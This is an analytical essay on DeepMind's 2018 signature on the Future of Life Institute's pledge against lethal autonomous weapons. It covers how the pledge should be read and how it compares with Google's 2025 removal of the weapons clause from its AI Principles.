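# DeepMind's Signature on the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

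## How DeepMind came to sign in July 2018, and who else signed

On 18 July 2018 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in Stockholm at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main research meetings. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that select and engage human targets without human intervention. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that wrote the pledge, hosts it and collects the signatures. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped organise the pledge. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was among the organisations that had signed by that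 day. Its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed as individuals.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the page that holds the text, is dated 6 June, but Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, FLI's announcement from Stockholm, is dated 18 July. FLI may have circulated the text before the launch, since some 2,400 people had already signed when Tegmark announced it, and this could explain the earlier date. But the dates on FLI's pages are not reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which researchers made public in July 2015, has a publication date of February 2016. It is certain only that DeepMind had signed the pledge by 18 July.

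### The sale to Google and the earlier letters

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it for $600m in January 2014, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis says the sale came with the condition that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would be used for "military or intelligence purposes". Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, quotes him in the essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

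The evidence for this condition is testimony, since neither company has published the sale papers. The best support for it comes from an interview in TIME. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, described the condition to Hassabis as a contract he had signed in 2014, and asked whether he had compromised on it. Hassabis replied that he did not think so, and spoke of a more dangerous world and the need to work with governments. He did not dispute that the contract had existed. (Perrigo calls the condition a "pledge", which invites confusion with the FLI document. The two have different parties and different terms.)

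Hodson describes another agreement from the same negotiations, citing a person familiar with them. Under this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, an ethics board would take control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build, meaning a system able to do any intellectual work a human can. Another of Hodson's sources said all three founders were on that board. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about it. It is unclear whether the term on military use was in this agreement or elsewhere in the sale papers.

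The founders' public record on autonomous weapons begins with the open letter of 2015. Walsh and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, presented it at that year's IJCAI in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among its signers at the launch. They warned of an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare or expensive materials and would be cheap to mass-produce, so once a major military power pushed ahead with them, they would spread to black markets and from there to terrorists and dictators. They also feared that a public backlash against AI weapons could curtail AI's other benefits. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop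 Killer Robots (2015) listed Hassabis among the notable signatories, with his title at Google DeepMind. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, and Geoffrey Hinton, also at Google, among the early signers.

Two years later Walsh organised a second letter, this time from the founders of robotics and AI companies to the United Nations. It was prompted by a cancelled meeting. Governments had set up a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but cancelled the group's first meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders implored the treaty's members "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*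 (2017) lists Hassabis and Suleyman as signatories for DeepMind, but not Legg. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more guarded than the accompanying press release, which mentioned a ban. In the letter, the founders asked governments only to prevent an arms race and protect civilians.

In the spring of 2018, Google staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon develop AI tools for drones under Project Maven, and many of them protested. The Verge noted, in a report that MacSurfer (2018) reproduces, that the tools were not themselves weapons. Within weeks Google published its AI Principles, in which it ruled out building AI weapons. MIT Technology Review credited this promise to the outrage of employees. Google wrote the principles itself and could change them, and they have no connection with FLI. Readers have confused them with the FLI pledge ever since, because the two came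 out so close together and sound so alike in headlines.

### The names on the list

"Google DeepMind" is the first organisation listed under the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. In 2018 that name meant the London laboratory. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and gave the name to the combined unit. The list continues with the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the robot maker Clearpath and University College London. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list of organisations. DeepMind was therefore the only laboratory of a large technology company to sign in its own name. Many small firms, learned societies and campaign groups also signed, as did the Sisters of St. Francis and the California Transhumanist Party.

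Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman are the first three individual signatories, each listed as "DeepMind, Co-Founder". Elon Musk is fourth. He had co-founded OpenAI, among other companies, and is its closest link to the pledge's leading names. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, is fifth. Other signatories from Google include Jay Yagnik, a vice president at Google AI, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a distinguished scientist there, and Vincent Vanhoucke, who directed robotics at Google Brain. The academic signatories include Russell, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA.

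At least two dozen DeepMind researchers and engineers other than the founders signed the pledge, including Raia Hadsell, Razvan Pascanu and Timothy Lillicrap. At least as many people from Google signed, most of them software engineers. Those who put "Google" after their names were making a personal promise and gave their employer's name for identification. This applies to Dean too, despite his seniority, and the page lists organisations and individuals separately.

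Early counts of the signatories differ, most likely because the list was growing while reporters wrote. Conn gives over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* (2018), which originated at Walsh's university, gives 150 companies. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, an NPR story, gives more than 170 organisations, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk and fellow tech giants pledge to only use AI* gives 172. The website of the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), which signed, later gave a total of over 230 organisations and 3,000 individuals. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice from DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, puts the number of organisations at close to 300 by 27 August.

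Any count of the organisations that signed is approximate, because anyone can add a name through a form on FLI's page. Neuron Soundware and Rushboard Technologies each appear twice, and one entry among the organisations reads only "founder". In 2026 the page's counter showed 5,218 signatures, while the 2015 letter has more than 34,000. That letter was open to the general public and had a three-year start, so the gap is weak evidence of anything, though a promise about one's own conduct would probably attract fewer signatures than an appeal to governments.

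In November 2025, nine months after Google removed the weapons clause from its AI Principles, the pledge still listed "Google DeepMind" first among the organisations and DeepMind's three founders first among the individuals.

### What was new, and what people made of it

The signers of the 2015 and 2017 open letters had asked governments to act. The 2018 signers also called for "strong international norms, regulations and laws", but since such laws did not exist, they wrote, "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", and they pledged not to develop such weapons. The Verge reported that the people involved had never before made this commitment. Tegmark called it "shifting from talk to action".

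DeepMind's role had also changed since 2017. That year, two of its founders signed a letter under the company's name, but as founders. In 2018, DeepMind itself signed the pledge, and Legg signed along with the other two founders.

DeepMind seems to have offered no public explanation at the time, so its reasons for signing are harder to say. Conn's announcement quotes Tegmark, Walsh and Ryan Gariepy, the founder of Clearpath, but no one from DeepMind. Gariepy said that the spread of these weapons endangered the citizens of every country. NPR and The Verge named DeepMind's three founders in their reports but didn't quote them.

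Some of the reasons are easy to guess. Hassabis had backed a ban for three years. If the 2014 sale condition still held, DeepMind was already out of all military and intelligence work, so a promise about one class of weapon ruled out nothing it was free to do. Signing was also consistent with Google's position, since Google had just renounced AI weapons under pressure from its staff. The pledge did add a public commitment. The sale condition was a private matter between buyer and seller, and outsiders had no text to hold either of them to, whereas anyone can read the pledge.

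The pledge's organisers hoped mainly to influence governments. According to Conn, 26 countries, including China, had by then supported some kind of ban, and the signers wanted the next UN meeting, in August, to move towards an international agreement. Tegmark compared autonomous weapons with bioweapons, which he thought equally "disgusting and destabilizing", and Conn pointed out that states had managed to ban biological and chemical weapons. Other campaigners had the landmine treaties in mind. The idea was that if enough of the people able to build such weapons publicly refused, the work would carry a stigma and governments would find it easier to agree on a ban.

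There was some recent evidence that this kind of pressure could work. Earlier in 2018, dozens of AI and robotics researchers had boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm on software for "AI-based" missiles. Meyer (2018) reports in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that the university denied building killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The Verge cited this alongside the protest at Google and concluded that collective action could make a difference. Both are fair examples of collective action, but the protesters opposed a particular project at a particular institution and could withhold their work from it, whereas the pledge had no such target.

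Paul Scharre, a military analyst who wrote a book on AI and warfare, doubted that the pledge would have any effect on international policy. He saw a lack of "sustained engagement from AI researchers" with the officials who would have to write the rules. He also said, in the Verge report that MacSurfer carries, that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise. At least 30 countries already had supervised autonomous weapons for shooting down rockets and missiles, but Conn's announcement expressly excluded such purely defensive systems from its definition. Scharre said the real argument was over "the middle space" between these cases, on which he found the organisers' press release "somewhat ambiguous".

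The Verge gave the example of a gun turret that picks out a person by itself and then waits for a human operator to approve the shot. If the operator approves every shot without really looking, it is hard to say whether the machine or the human made the decision. The Verge added that Google and KAIST had both left themselves free to build military AI for non-lethal purposes, but judged that a promise not to put a computer solely in charge of killing was still better than none.

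## What the pledge forbids and whom it binds

The pledge has fewer than 300 words, and only one sentence contains the promise. In the rest, the signers give their reasons and appeal to governments and other companies. The text on FLI's page today matches the one reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, from July 2018, so FLI does not seem to have changed the wording since the launch.

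### The two reasons

The signers' moral reason, in the Future of Life Institute's text, is that machines should not make decisions to kill "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". The word "nobody" points to the familiar worry that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame somebody else, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The word "others" extends the objection to cases where somebody is culpable. If a state made commanders legally answerable for everything their autonomous weapons did, the signers would still object, because the commander would be answering for a machine's decision.

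The signers' practical reason concerns the consequences of autonomous weapons, which would remove "the risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. An attacker could kill without endangering soldiers and without anyone being sure who was responsible. The signers feared that such weapons, linked to surveillance data, would become instruments of oppression. They also thought that a single group acting alone could start an arms race that the world had neither the technical tools nor the institutions to manage. These predictions could fail, or states could build the missing institutions. The moral reason does not depend on the predictions, so it would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon used by one careful army.

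The reason for the pledge affects how far it reaches. If the objection is to letting a machine decide to kill, responsibility falls mainly on those who build or use a weapon that does so. If the objection is to an arms race, suppliers who never see a weapon may also be contributing to it.

### Which weapons count

The signers define lethal autonomous weapons only in passing, as weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", where "engaging" means attacking. This wording doesn't limit the targets to people. That restriction comes from the word "lethal" and from FLI's announcement, in which Conn describes weapons that find and kill people with no human "in-the-loop" to give final approval. Conn excludes systems that only defend against other weapons, as well as today's drones, which humans control. Nobody signed the announcement, but FLI issued it to launch the pledge,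 so it is the best guide to what the organisers meant.

Some weapons are still hard to classify. For example, a munition might search for radar stations by itself and destroy one with its crew inside. It is aimed at equipment but kills people, and it does more than defend against other weapons. The pledge's wording covers it, and Conn's probably does too, although a manufacturer could argue that the munition never targets a person.

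The US Defense Department has its own definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The same is true of the pledge, so it could cover a crude weapon with no machine learning.

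The two definitions use almost the same words but cover different weapons. The Pentagon's has no exception for defence, so it counts an automatic gun that shoots down missiles as an autonomous weapon, while FLI does not count the gun as a lethal autonomous weapon. Supervised weapons are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* equates them with "human-on-the-loop" weapons, which a person watches and can stop. A person "in the loop" has to approve the attack. By Conn's standard, a supervised weapon that kills people is a lethal autonomous weapon, because nobody authorises each killing. The pledge's phrase "without human intervention" is more open to argument, since a supervisor could intervene.

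The definitions also serve different purposes. The pledge's signers renounce the weapons it defines, while the Pentagon sets conditions for building and using the weapons its own definition covers. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, the policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US military could therefore follow its own policy and still acquire a weapon that DeepMind has promised not to help build. A customer's assurance that it obeys US law and policy does not show that selling to it is consistent with the pledge.

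In September 2026, the United Nations expert group whose cancelled meeting prompted the founders' letter of 2017 also agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and fatally attack a target without intervention by its operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the looser wording could cover parts of a network, such as a sensor or an analytical engine, merely because they can contribute to an attack. If so, an AI model that picks out targets could be part of the weapon, and its maker would be taking part in the weapon's development instead of supporting it from outside. But the signers of 2018 did not have this text, and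 not every state puts much weight on it. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis that the description was without prejudice to future understandings.

### "Neither participate in nor support"

The promise covers the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. Development would include research, design and testing, and trade would include buying as well as selling. An AI laboratory is most likely to be involved in development, but it could also be involved in use, for example by running the computers that a weapon's software depended on during an attack.

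Participating means doing some of the work. "Support" has to mean something more, or the word would be redundant, but FLI's page doesn't define it. The pledge also omits "knowingly", which a lawyer drafting a contract might have included. There are two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, a signer supports lethal autonomous weapons only if it knowingly helps develop or use a particular weapon. This limits the promise to what a signer can control. It also fits the pledge's wording, since signers refuse to support the development or use of these weapons, not everyone who wants them. Without some such limit, a firm that sold payroll software to an army would break the pledge.

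On the wide reading, a seller breaks the pledge by supplying useful technology to a buyer who wants such weapons, even if the seller doesn't know of any particular one. This reading better fits the signers' practical aim of stigmatising and preventing an arms race, because a supplier can speed up an arms race without ever seeing a weapon. The narrow reading is also easy to evade, because a seller can avoid knowing about a weapon by not asking.

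### Four invented cases

Suppose a firm writes software that lets a ship's gun shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. The exception for defence against other weapons applies, so the gun is not a lethal autonomous weapon and the firm keeps its promise on both readings. If the navy also planned to let the gun fire by itself at crewed aircraft, a firm that knew of the plan and kept helping would break the promise on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, the firm would break it even if it didn't know of the plan.

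A program might sift drone footage and propose targets, which an officer approves or rejects one by one. If the officer really makes the final decision, the firm that sells the program keeps its promise on both readings, but it may have no way to check this. The officer may be approving everything on the screen, as in The Verge's example of the gun turret, or the army may have switched from approving single targets to approving types of target, such as any truck on a certain road. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft that the UN expert group has since replaced, covered the second possibility. Under that draft, a weapon could still be a lethal autonomous weapon if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. That seems right, since a person who chooses a type of target has not decided to kill anyone in particular. If the army made this change, the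 firm would break its promise on the narrow reading if it kept helping once it knew. On the wide reading, it would have broken its promise when it sold the program, if the army had wanted such a weapon at the time.

Published research is an easier case. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method for recognising objects in video, and years later a weapons maker builds it into an autonomous drone. The laboratory did not break the pledge on the narrow reading, because it knew of no weapon, or on the wide reading, because it had no buyer. If "support" covered any help that a scientist might have foreseen, many of the academics who signed would have broken the pledge by publishing useful work on computer vision, and they can hardly have meant that. It would be different if the weapons maker had commissioned the research.

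The readings differ most clearly when a company sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry with no limits on its use. Google's 2026 Pentagon contract raises a version of this case. On the narrow reading, the company keeps its promise until it learns that the ministry is using the model for a particular lethal autonomous weapon. On the wide reading, it breaks its promise by making the sale if the ministry wants such weapons. It can be hard to establish what a ministry wants. For example, a ministry with rules for approving autonomous weapons has not ruled them out, but it may have no plans to build lethal ones.

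The narrow reading is closer to the pledge's wording, but this last case shows that it needs a correction. A company that has good reason to expect its model to end up in such a weapon, and sells it without setting limits or asking questions, should not be able to use ignorance as a defence. With that correction, the two readings would often lead to the same answer, though not where a seller has made honest enquiries and been deceived.

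### Who "we, the undersigned" are

The pledge binds DeepMind most clearly, since it signed as an organisation. The list gives only its name and names no officer who signed on its behalf. The entry's wording predates the 2023 merger, since Conn and the World Economic Forum both used the name "Google DeepMind" in July 2018.

The pledge does not bind Google, because a subsidiary's promise does not by itself commit its parent company. Jeff Dean's personal signature does not change this. Google's position is still awkward, because it owns DeepMind and can direct its work. If Google told DeepMind to help with a lethal autonomous weapon, DeepMind could not comply without breaking the pledge. If Google sold a model that DeepMind had built and the model was used in such a weapon, DeepMind might also have supported the weapon, depending on how "support" is read and what DeepMind knew.

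It is harder to tell whether the pledge binds the unit formed by the merger with Google Brain, but the stronger case is that it does. The combined unit took the name under which the laboratory had signed, and Hassabis led both. An organisation usually remains bound by its promises when it absorbs another. If the unit's leaders thought that the pledge covered only the old laboratory, they could have said so or asked FLI to change the entry, which still stood in November 2025. On the other side, the staff of Google Brain had made no promise as a group, and one could argue that a small London laboratory cannot commit a much larger unit that did not yet exist.

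The three founders are also bound personally. The label "DeepMind, Co-Founder" identifies them but does not limit the promise to their time there. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. The pledge still binds him, so he may not take part in or support work on lethal autonomous weapons at Microsoft, but it does not bind Microsoft, which never signed. A researcher who joined DeepMind after 2018 has made no personal promise, though the organisation's promise restricts the work it can properly assign.

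Nobody can enforce the pledge, so it relies on the signers' concern for their reputations. The text provides for no monitor or penalty, and FLI has no right to inspect a signatory's contracts, so outsiders depend on journalists, leaks and employees who speak up to learn of a breach. A court is unlikely to enforce the promise, since the signers received nothing in return and English law does not generally enforce such promises unless they are made by deed. The pledge also has no end date and no procedure for withdrawing. A signer who wanted to leave could presumably ask FLI to delete the name, but silence or a change in some other policy is not a withdrawal.

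### "These currently being absent"

The signers introduce their promise with the words "these currently being absent", where "these" refers to the laws against autonomous weapons that they wanted from governments. The phrase most naturally gives their reason for making the promise, which is that governments have not acted. It could also be a condition, so that the promise would lapse once strong laws existed, but the signers did not write "until". A signer would also gain little from the lapse, because the new laws would presumably forbid much the same conduct. The difference would matter if states adopted a weak treaty and a company claimed that this released it from the pledge.

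No such treaty exists yet. According to ThePrint, states agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons, but binding standards specific to them are "virtually non-existent". Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Even if they are right, the signers asked for laws against this kind of weapon, and existing law governs how armies may use weapons in general.

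The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The expert group finished its report in early September 2026. It sets out elements of a possible "instrument", the diplomats' word for an agreement whose legal force is still open. Sari called the report a diplomatic breakthrough, but in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

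The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia also blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official told Deen for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The conference never formally adopted its agenda.

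*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same result. At around two in the morning, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States have given themselves until 2028 to produce the instrument and have not settled whether it will be binding.

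The meeting's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. Tegmark, whose institute organised the pledge, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Some observers now want willing states to write a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could veto it. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the largest arms producers might well stay out.

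The laws that the signers called for in 2018 still do not exist, so the promise holds even if it was conditional on their absence. An instrument in 2028 would not necessarily change that. The signers asked for strong laws against these weapons, but according to Løvold, the drafts at Geneva had at one point already shrunk to text that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

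## How the pledge was read when Google dropped its weapons clause in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the section titled "Applications we will not pursue", which included the weapons clause. Hassabis, by then chief executive of the merged Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the change. Campaigners accused Google of breaking a promise, and at least one columnist contrasted the post with Hassabis's signature on the FLI pledge.

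### The deleted list and its replacement

When Google published its AI principles in June 2018, it listed four kinds of technology it would not "design or deploy". The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second, the weapons clause, covered weapons and any other technology made or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The other two were surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

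Only the first item allowed Google to weigh benefits against risks. The weapons clause committed Google to staying out of weapons whatever the benefits, but left it free to do a good deal of other work for armed forces. In the same announcement, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google never presented the list as permanent. In 2018 it cited its "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and by April 2024 it had a line under the list warning that it "may evolve". Tiku and De Vynck reported in the Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the section was still online on the Thursday before the change. The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons* reports that Google also added a note to the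 2018 announcement directing readers to the new version.

Google's new *AI Principles* have no list of excluded uses. The closest thing to one is a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's work in line with social responsibility, users' goals and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The promise of oversight applies to all of Google's AI and does not require a person to approve an attack.

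The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, but the commitment is certainly weaker. In 2018 Google used nearly the same words to define technology it would not build. Now they describe one of several aims, alongside users' goals, and Google doesn't say which comes first if a customer's goals conflict with human rights.

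The new principles also apply to DeepMind. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) presents Google's products and research as applications of the principles, and King is a vice president at Google DeepMind.

### The reasons Google gave

Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, explained the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*, which also announced a new version of the company's safety framework. They argued that AI had grown from "a niche research topic in the lab" into something almost as common as mobile phones. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published their own frameworks, which companies could now use. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared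 values should work together to create AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention weapons or the deleted list.

Google would now judge each piece of work by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether the work needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. Neither test was new. In 2018 Google had already told staff to consider how unique a technology was and whether the company was supplying general-purpose or custom tools. But at that time Google applied these tests in addition to its list of exclusions. Since February 2025 it has had to use them to decide cases that the list used to rule out in advance.

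In an interview with Perrigo that April, Hassabis said Google's bespoke work for governments would be in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had "a moral duty" to help. These examples do little to justify removing the weapons clause, because the clause had never prevented such work. Cybersecurity was the first item on Google's 2018 list of military work it would continue.

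Hassabis also mentioned DeepSeek and Llama, AI models that anyone can download and use for anything. Their existence is a fair reason to think that withholding a general-purpose model achieves little. It is a weaker reason to allow Google to design weapons, since designing a weapon is custom work. Competition between states is a better reason, because if democracies are in danger and need the best technology, a leading company's flat refusal to work on weapons hurts them. The signers of the pledge also expected a dangerous world, but they thought an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons would make every country less safe, including the one that was ahead.

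Tiku and De Vynck also note that Google's restrictions had made it an outlier among leading AI developers. In late 2024 OpenAI had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic had arranged for US defence agencies to use its models through Palantir, a defence contractor. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who used to work on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told them it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality".

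### The clause and the pledge compared

| | The weapons clause | The pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Google | DeepMind, its three founders and the other signatories |
| Which weapons | Any weapon or other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them | Lethal autonomous weapons only |
| Which acts | Designing or deploying AI | Taking part in or supporting development, manufacture, trade or use |
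| Who could change it | Google, at any time | Nobody has a stated power to change it, and the text has no procedure for leaving |
| Whether it still stands | No: Google removed it on 4 February 2025 | Yes: "Google DeepMind" was still on the list in November 2025 |

Google's clause covered many more weapons than the pledge did. A missile that a pilot aims and fires is outside the pledge because a human chooses the target, but Google had promised not to design one. The clause probably also covered software that proposes people as targets for an officer to approve, since such software directly helps to injure people. It covered nearly every lethal autonomous weapon, although Google might have disputed whether it applied to cases like a munition that seeks out radar stations and kills their crews.

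The pledge covers more kinds of involvement than Google's weapons clause, in which Google promised only not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons. A company that sold a general-purpose model to a weapons maker could say it had done neither. The same sale would breach the pledge, even on the narrow reading of "support", if the signer knew the model was meant for a particular lethal autonomous weapon.

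Google could delete the clause it had written, but it could not release DeepMind from the pledge in the same way. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the pledge in their post. Everything in the post is compatible with refusing to work on lethal autonomous weapons, since national security work includes much else, though one could take it as a hint that Hassabis no longer felt bound by his own signature.

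Removing the clause made the pledge more important in practice. Until then, a DeepMind researcher asked to work on an autonomous weapon could have objected under Google's own rules. Afterwards, the pledge was probably the only public document in which DeepMind ruled out any kind of weapon.

### The charge of reversal

Three days after the change, the columnist Parmy Olson connected it to the pledge in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, a Bloomberg column carried by Business Standard. She was troubled that "Hassabis, of all people" had put his name to the justification. In 2018, she wrote, he "sang a vastly different tune" and joined more than 2,400 others in pledging not to work on autonomous weapons. She concluded that the promise "hasn't counted for much".

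It is not quite clear which promise she meant, since she also calls Google's own principles a "pledge". She leaves out that DeepMind had signed as an organisation, a fact that would have helped her argument. Later in the column she recommends an FLI proposal for national authorities to regulate military AI much as they regulate nuclear facilities, but she doesn't mention that FLI organised the pledge.

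Olson was right if she meant Google's promise, which Google had just deleted. But the events of that week do not show that Hassabis broke the pledge he had signed. Announcing that Google would judge military work case by case was not the same as building a lethal autonomous weapon or supplying anything to a buyer who wanted one. The announcement was not a breach even on the wide reading of "support", though it removed an obstacle to one.

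Her charge is more persuasive as a judgement of Hassabis's attitude. In 2018 he had put his name to a campaign to stigmatise lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 he defended the removal of a ban that had covered nearly all such weapons and many others, and he did not add even a sentence saying that lethal autonomous weapons would remain off limits.

### Hassabis's claim of continuity

Within days, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Hassabis said, "I don't think we should have lethal autonomous weapons," according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He said he was already on record with this view and that "our values and our intent" had not changed. But he added that some countries were building these weapons, which was "just a reality".

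This is good evidence that Hassabis had not changed his mind about the weapons, but weaker evidence that he still felt bound by the pledge, which he did not name. When he said he was on record, he could have meant the pledge or the 2015 open letter. He was also giving an opinion about which weapons should exist, whereas the pledge is a promise about what its signers will do. Someone could sincerely wish that no country had lethal autonomous weapons and still help build them because a rival was doing so. Hassabis did not say he would do this, and the pledge forbids it, with no exception for weapons that others already have.

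In April Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 sale condition. Hassabis answered by discussing Google's principles, which he said had not changed. He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

This is partly true. Google had promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks, and the rewritten principles kept the words about international law and human rights. But Google's 2018 rules barred it from designing weapons whatever the benefit, whereas after February 2025 a large enough benefit could justify doing so. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) objects, correctly as far as the text of the principles goes, that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged.

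Hassabis may have meant the values behind the text. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he told Axios, and he said he was comfortable that Google had the right committees and senior staff to think through the tricky trade-offs. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and those people could leave or change their minds. The written list of exclusions had given the public less need to trust them. Neither Hassabis nor his interviewers brought up the pledge. He could have made a stronger claim of continuity about it, since its text was unchanged and neither he nor DeepMind had publicly renounced it.

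### What the critics said

Most of the coverage did not mention the 2018 pledge. Tiku and De Vynck wrote about Google's 2018 principles and the sale condition, and the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* covers the principles and the protests over Project Maven. The Washington Post's report and Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* both use the word "pledge" for Google's own principles. A reader who vaguely remembered the 2018 pledge could easily have concluded that Google had withdrawn from it, although Google had never signed it.

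Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treats the episode as proof that "voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". The group was unsure how far Google had followed its old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them. In 2022, for example, Google workers cited them in a protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, according to Computer Weekly. The argument about voluntary guidelines also applies to the pledge, and its signers would probably not object, since they had asked for laws too. DeepMind's staff can still cite the pledge, just as Google's workers cited the principles.

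In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi says that Google has set a "dangerous precedent". According to Computer Weekly, he was worried about mass surveillance, semi-automated drone strikes and software that generates targets to speed up the decision to kill. The pledge doesn't cover surveillance or strikes that a human really approves, so it could not replace the protection that critics with these worries had lost. That may be one reason they did not mention the pledge.

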